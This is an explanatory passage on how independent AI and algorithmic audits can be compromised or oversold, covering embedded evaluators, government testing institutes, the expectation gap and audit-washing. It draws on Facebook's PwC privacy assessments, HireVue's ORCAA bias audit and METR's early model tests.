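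Donations can bring other pressures. A donor who is worried about AI may prefer alarming results, and one with investments in a developer may prefer reassuring ones. Evaluators can disclose their donors, but they still depend on developers for access. A law could give them a right of access, or a developer could sign a multi-year contract that it could not cancel because of a critical report. Without such protection, an evaluator that refuses fees is more independent than a paid one in similar circumstances, but it can still lose its access.

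### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can notice things that nobody would think to request formally. They might learn in casual conversation that staff distrust a particular test, or that an untested model is already in use.

An evaluator who eats lunch with the people whose work they judge may come to see a shortcut as reasonable because they know how tired the team was. David Beim of Columbia University reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks in 2009 and found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks.

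The Gujarat experiment offers little guidance on this danger, because auditors there spent only about three days a year at each plant. Better incentives made those visiting auditors more truthful, but they may not have the same effect on auditors who share an office with the company's staff for a year.

Measures to protect trade secrets could make the problem worse. According to Reuters, the options under discussion included having a developer's employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Staff may speak less freely in front of an observer, and an evaluator working at only one developer cannot compare it with others.

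Staggered rotation could limit how close auditors become to the company while keeping some of the team's knowledge. If two members of a six-person team were replaced every six months, each would serve 18 months and four experienced people would remain after each change. Someone who had never worked on site could also review the team's conclusions. At Anthropic, such a review would require a rule change, because the embedded team must keep its work confidential from other METR researchers.

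### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the American and British testing institutes, so neither depends on fees from developers. The British institute is large for this field, with more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. It publishes more about its methods and findings than most governments do.

Both institutes, however, belong to departments that want the AI industry to grow. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, which renamed the centre in 2025 and gave it the added task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The British institute's parent department has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the use of AI in public services. A very critical report could embarrass a minister who had just announced such an agreement.

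Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this affects the tests. In August 2026 the Trump administration told a few technology firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Hatheway (2026) had earlier argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the process would not be independent enough, because industry executives were to help design the reviews.

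The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two roles in 1974. A similar separation for AI would remove one conflict of interest, but the new oversight body would still need skilled staff and a legal right of access.

### Staff who change sides

Most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs join the private sector, according to Hatheway. Evaluators therefore recruit from developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage worked there before co-founding AVERI.

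Auditors who used to work for a developer know where it keeps its records and which internal tests its staff take seriously. They may also have friends there, a grudge, or shares they cannot quickly sell because the company is private. An evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer may soften a report, though exposing a hard-to-find fault could also impress the developer.

A long ban on all audit work by former employees of AI companies would remove scarce experts from the field. Barring them only from audits of their former employer would lose less of their expertise, since they could still audit its competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which a recent employee does a specific technical task for an audit but does not lead it.

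### A few insiders or many outsiders

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to a large group of more independent auditors with little access. People who favour a small group argue that a developer can screen six people and protect its secrets from them, but could not do this with six hundred. They add that the most serious problems may be in unreleased models and internal records, which most outside researchers never see.

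People who favour having many auditors, by contrast, argue that a developer can influence six people more easily than six hundred. A researcher with ordinary access has little to lose by publishing, and different teams may try different methods. Developers could give these researchers free queries and computing power while keeping the model's internals secret.

A calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, and each outside team has a 10% chance. If the outside teams' chances are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one of nine teams will find it. If the embedded team would publish only half of such findings, the public has a 30% chance of learning about the fault from that team. With four outside teams that publish everything they find, the chance is 34%.

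Outside teams will not find a fault that exists only in a model the company uses internally, however many teams look. They are also likely to miss the same faults as each other, because researchers often read the same papers and use the same tools. A small group may not have all the access it needs either. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved.

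Two measurements would help decide between the systems. Embedded teams could deposit their findings with a trusted third party before the developer sees a draft, and the third party could later report how many serious findings were never made public. A second team could recheck a random sample of each embedded team's work to see whether embedded teams judge more leniently the longer they stay.

Meanwhile, outside researchers could examine the released versions of the same models. If they found most of the faults on the deposited list, there would be a strong case for a wide field of outside evaluators. If the worst faults appeared only in internal models or records, developers would need to admit embedded evaluators, and the second team's results would indicate how often to replace them. Reliable results might take years because there are so few developers and evaluators, but an embedded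 team could deposit its findings as early as its next report.

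## Whether a limited audit helps or misleads

Even a fully independent auditor may examine only one product or see only the documents a company supplies. People disagree about whether such a limited audit is better than none.

Supporters argue that a brief examination can catch obvious faults. It also gives auditors practice and shows a company which records a deeper audit will require. Brundage and colleagues accept audits at AAL-1, their lowest level, as a starting point, but warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

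Critics argue that a limited audit lends credibility to claims nobody has checked. They call it audit-washing when a company uses an audit to appear more trustworthy than the auditor's work justifies. A favourable report may also help the company resist deeper scrutiny, or persuade legislators that the problem is solved.

### The expectation gap

Accounting researchers call the difference between what readers think an auditor has done and what the auditor did the "expectation gap". In a clean audit, the auditor's opinion is only that the company's accounts contain no material errors, but many people take it to mean that the company is honest and financially healthy. A company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt.

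The gap has several causes. Some readers expect the impossible, such as an auditor finding every fraud. Sometimes the auditor did less than professional standards require, or the standards are lower than readers could reasonably expect. Better explanations help only with the first problem. The other two require supervising careless auditors and rewriting weak standards.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, orders some companies to have outsiders assess how they protect personal data. In *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, Hoofnagle argues that many people in policy wrongly believe these assessments are as rigorous as a formal audit, and that this mistake lets the FTC and the companies oversell them.

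### Facebook's privacy assessments

A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and pay for an outside assessment every two years. David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy".

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, shows the limits of the privacy assessments required by FTC orders. Facebook and Google, both under such orders, chose attestation, in which the auditor examines management's own statement. Both also wrote their own checklists instead of using the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this to a high jumper designing the bar. The assessor confirms only that the company met the standard it set for itself.

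The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that its privacy programme consisted of nine assertions by management, supported by 61 controls. PwC (2017) tested the controls by questioning staff, watching them work and inspecting samples of evidence. PwC therefore did more than accept management's word, but the controls it tested were ones management had chosen.

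The FTC itself had trouble understanding the scope of the assessments. It wrote to Facebook in 2015 and again in 2017 to ask how far they covered companies that Facebook had bought. PwC replied in 2015 that it had left out acquired companies that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", and offered to speak to FTC staff.

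PwC's 2017 report covered the two years to 11 February 2017. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reported that PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. PwC based this opinion on the programme "set forth in Management's Assertion".

During those two years, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed personality profiles of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to a complaint by the SEC (2019), Facebook decided that the transfer broke its rules and told both parties to delete the data. In June 2016 the researcher admitted that he had also sold Cambridge Analytica much of the underlying data, on about 30 million users. Facebook did not disclose the violation in its reports to investors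 before March 2018, when the press reported the full story.

MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* noted that outsiders did not know whether PwC had heard about the data transfer. If Facebook had not told PwC, the assessment relied too heavily on what management chose to disclose. If PwC did know, it must have decided that the transfer did not undermine its conclusion, perhaps because Facebook had ordered the data deleted. Either way, a user who read the conclusion would have had no warning of the transfer.

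The assessments did sometimes find problems. In 2013 PwC found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked how phone makers handled its users' data, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*. The public version of the report omitted this finding. Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) reported that the finding became public only five years later, in a letter from Facebook to a US senator. Facebook called the finding an exception in an otherwise positive assessment.

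In 2019 the Department of Justice alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The new assessor had to gather facts and run tests independently rather than rely solely on management, and the Federal Trade Commission gained the power to approve or remove the assessor.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under these rules and reported gaps and weaknesses in the programme. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* later cited the assessor's findings in alleging that the company had broken the new order too, which the company had the right to contest. The assessor and the programme had both changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the stricter rules, but it suggests that they helped. The FTC had imposed those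 rules after a scandal, not because of the earlier assessments.

### HireVue's 2021 announcement

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. Researchers had criticized its use of facial analysis, and the company hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to look for bias. Kevin Parker, who led HireVue at the time, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that the company had sought outside evaluations partly to build trust.

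ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA did not examine the assessments that HireVue customises for particular clients. It called its work "not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms and warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. It had encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult case because difficult cases are more instructive.

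HireVue's January announcement called the same case "representative" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA had written that "the assessments" worked as advertised on fairness and bias. When HireVue quoted this sentence, it replaced "the" with its own name, so the finding seemed to cover everything it sold. The announcement linked to ORCAA's report, but readers had to open the report to discover the difference.

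The audit also led to at least one fix. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, usually because they contained too little speech. During the audit, HireVue found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers. It began scoring those answers automatically and reported that this closed the gap. ORCAA accepted HireVue's account of this and other fixes. An equal rate of human review also does not show that the candidates were scored more fairly.

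Commentators disagreed about the audit's value. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* called it an example for other businesses, and ORCAA reproduced the praise on its website. *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021) reposted an article in which the policy researcher Alex Engler wrote that the audit "supposedly exonerated" HireVue's algorithms. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) asked whether such audits reduce bias or are just good publicity. HireVue's audit appears to have reduced bias somewhat and also brought good publicity. ORCAA described the audit's limits clearly, and the misleading claims came from HireVue's account of ORCAA's work.

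### METR's early tests

METR tried to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. In 2023, while still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people then assumed that METR was an auditor or planned to become one.

METR later said that people should not think of it as having "audited" either model. It called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. Its staff had signed non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what they found. The companies had not formally committed to considering the results when deciding whether to release the models.

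METR also lacked enough access for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged these limits in its documentation, but doing so did not prevent the confusion.

METR mainly wanted to develop the science of evaluations, and it did not need to be an auditor to do that. A firm that sells audits would find it harder to turn down the title of auditor. METR still wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

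### Restricting the word "audit"

A law could reserve the word "audit" for work that meets a minimum standard. Companies could then no longer call a few days of tests an audit, and evaluators would not have to correct such claims themselves.

The objection is that companies would switch to another word. The FTC's order required an "assessment", yet FTC officials spoke of audits. Gray quotes the World Privacy Forum's criticism of these officials, which was that "An assessment is not an audit". Most readers would probably trust an "independent review" just as much.

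Legislators would also struggle to choose a minimum assurance level. If they chose AAL-2, there might be no AI audits for some time. If they chose AAL-1, they would give official approval to work that relies heavily on the company's statements.

Labelled assurance levels avoid this choice by showing readers how deep each audit went. But a company may advertise the label without explaining it, and readers could mistake "Level 1" for the highest level. A label for depth also gives little information about the criteria. PwC gave Facebook reasonable assurance, but readers could not have learned from that label that Facebook had written the checklist.

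### Audit cards

A short standard summary, which some researchers call an audit card, could cover scope, criteria and access as well as depth. The table shows what cards for the HireVue and Facebook reports might have contained.

| Question | ORCAA's audit of HireVue | PwC's assessments of Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| What did the auditor examine? | Ready-made assessments for early-career candidates | Facebook's privacy programme |
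| What did the auditor leave out? | Custom assessments; data security | Independently run affiliates, unless they used Facebook's controls |
| Who set the criteria? | US hiring guidelines; concerns that HireVue and ORCAA ranked together | Facebook's management |
| What evidence did the auditor use? | Interviews and company documents | Questions, observation and inspected samples |
| What did the auditor accept on trust? | That HireVue had made the fixes it reported | Not public |

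A card makes audits easier to compare, but people who see only a press release will not read it. ORCAA had already disclosed nearly everything in its column, and HireVue still called the case representative. A better rule would require a company to print the card beside any public claim about the audit. Even then, the card could not list a problem the company had hidden from the auditor.

### Expiry conditions

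Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards might lapse if the developer changed its filters. By the time HireVue announced the results of ORCAA's audit, its software had started to score short answers automatically, and ORCAA had not checked that change.

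Often only the company can tell when an assumption behind an audit has failed. Even if it must report every change, it may delay the report or argue that the change was too small to count. AI products change so often that a finding might stay valid for only days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine periodic audits with automated monitoring, but a company that wanted a cheap, limited audit might not pay for the monitoring.

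### Liability for misleading claims

Regulators could also penalise companies that misrepresent an audit. The FTC's 2019 settlement bars Facebook from misleading its assessor and makes executives liable for false certifications. Regulators can also challenge an audit's narrow scope. In 2017 the US government sued Upromise, a college-savings service, alleging in part that it had submitted assessments "impermissibly narrow in scope".

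Fear of lawsuits might lead companies to publish less and auditors to write more cautiously. Gray already describes the published privacy assessments as almost impenetrable. It can also be hard to prove that a claim is misleading. HireVue, for example, could argue that the audited case was representative of how it built its assessments, if not of its whole business.

A narrower rule would reduce these problems. The company would be liable only if its public statement contradicted the auditor's card, and the auditor would not be liable for the company's advertising. A regulator could compare "representative" with "not necessarily common or representative" without deciding whether the software was fair. This rule would probably do more than restricting the word "audit", because it would apply whatever the company called the work.

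### Evidence that could settle the question

Supporters of limited audits predict that companies will fix the faults auditors find and then accept deeper audits. An outside team could test the first prediction by checking a year later whether the companies had fixed the faults, which ORCAA did not do. It could also audit a random sample of the same companies more deeply and count the serious faults the first auditors missed. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of audit quality, which could include these checks.

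The second prediction can be tested in Illinois from 2028, when auditors may start with little more than documents. The early audits will have been useful preparation if auditors are rerunning safety tests by 2030, but critics will have the better case if auditors are still reading the same documents while companies advertise clean reports. Supporters can take little encouragement from New York City's hiring law, since few employers published audits in its first months.

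Researchers will find it harder to establish whether limited audits delay stronger rules, because nobody can observe the law that a legislature would otherwise have passed. They could instead record how often companies cite a limited audit when they oppose a bill or defend a lawsuit, and whether officials accept the argument. Gray cites one warning sign, a 2015 dissent in which FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it, but her colleagues pursued the case.

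The expectation gap is much easier to measure. Researchers could show one group HireVue's announcement alone and another group the announcement with an audit card, then ask both what the auditor had checked. If both groups made the same mistakes, the card would need a different design before any law required it.
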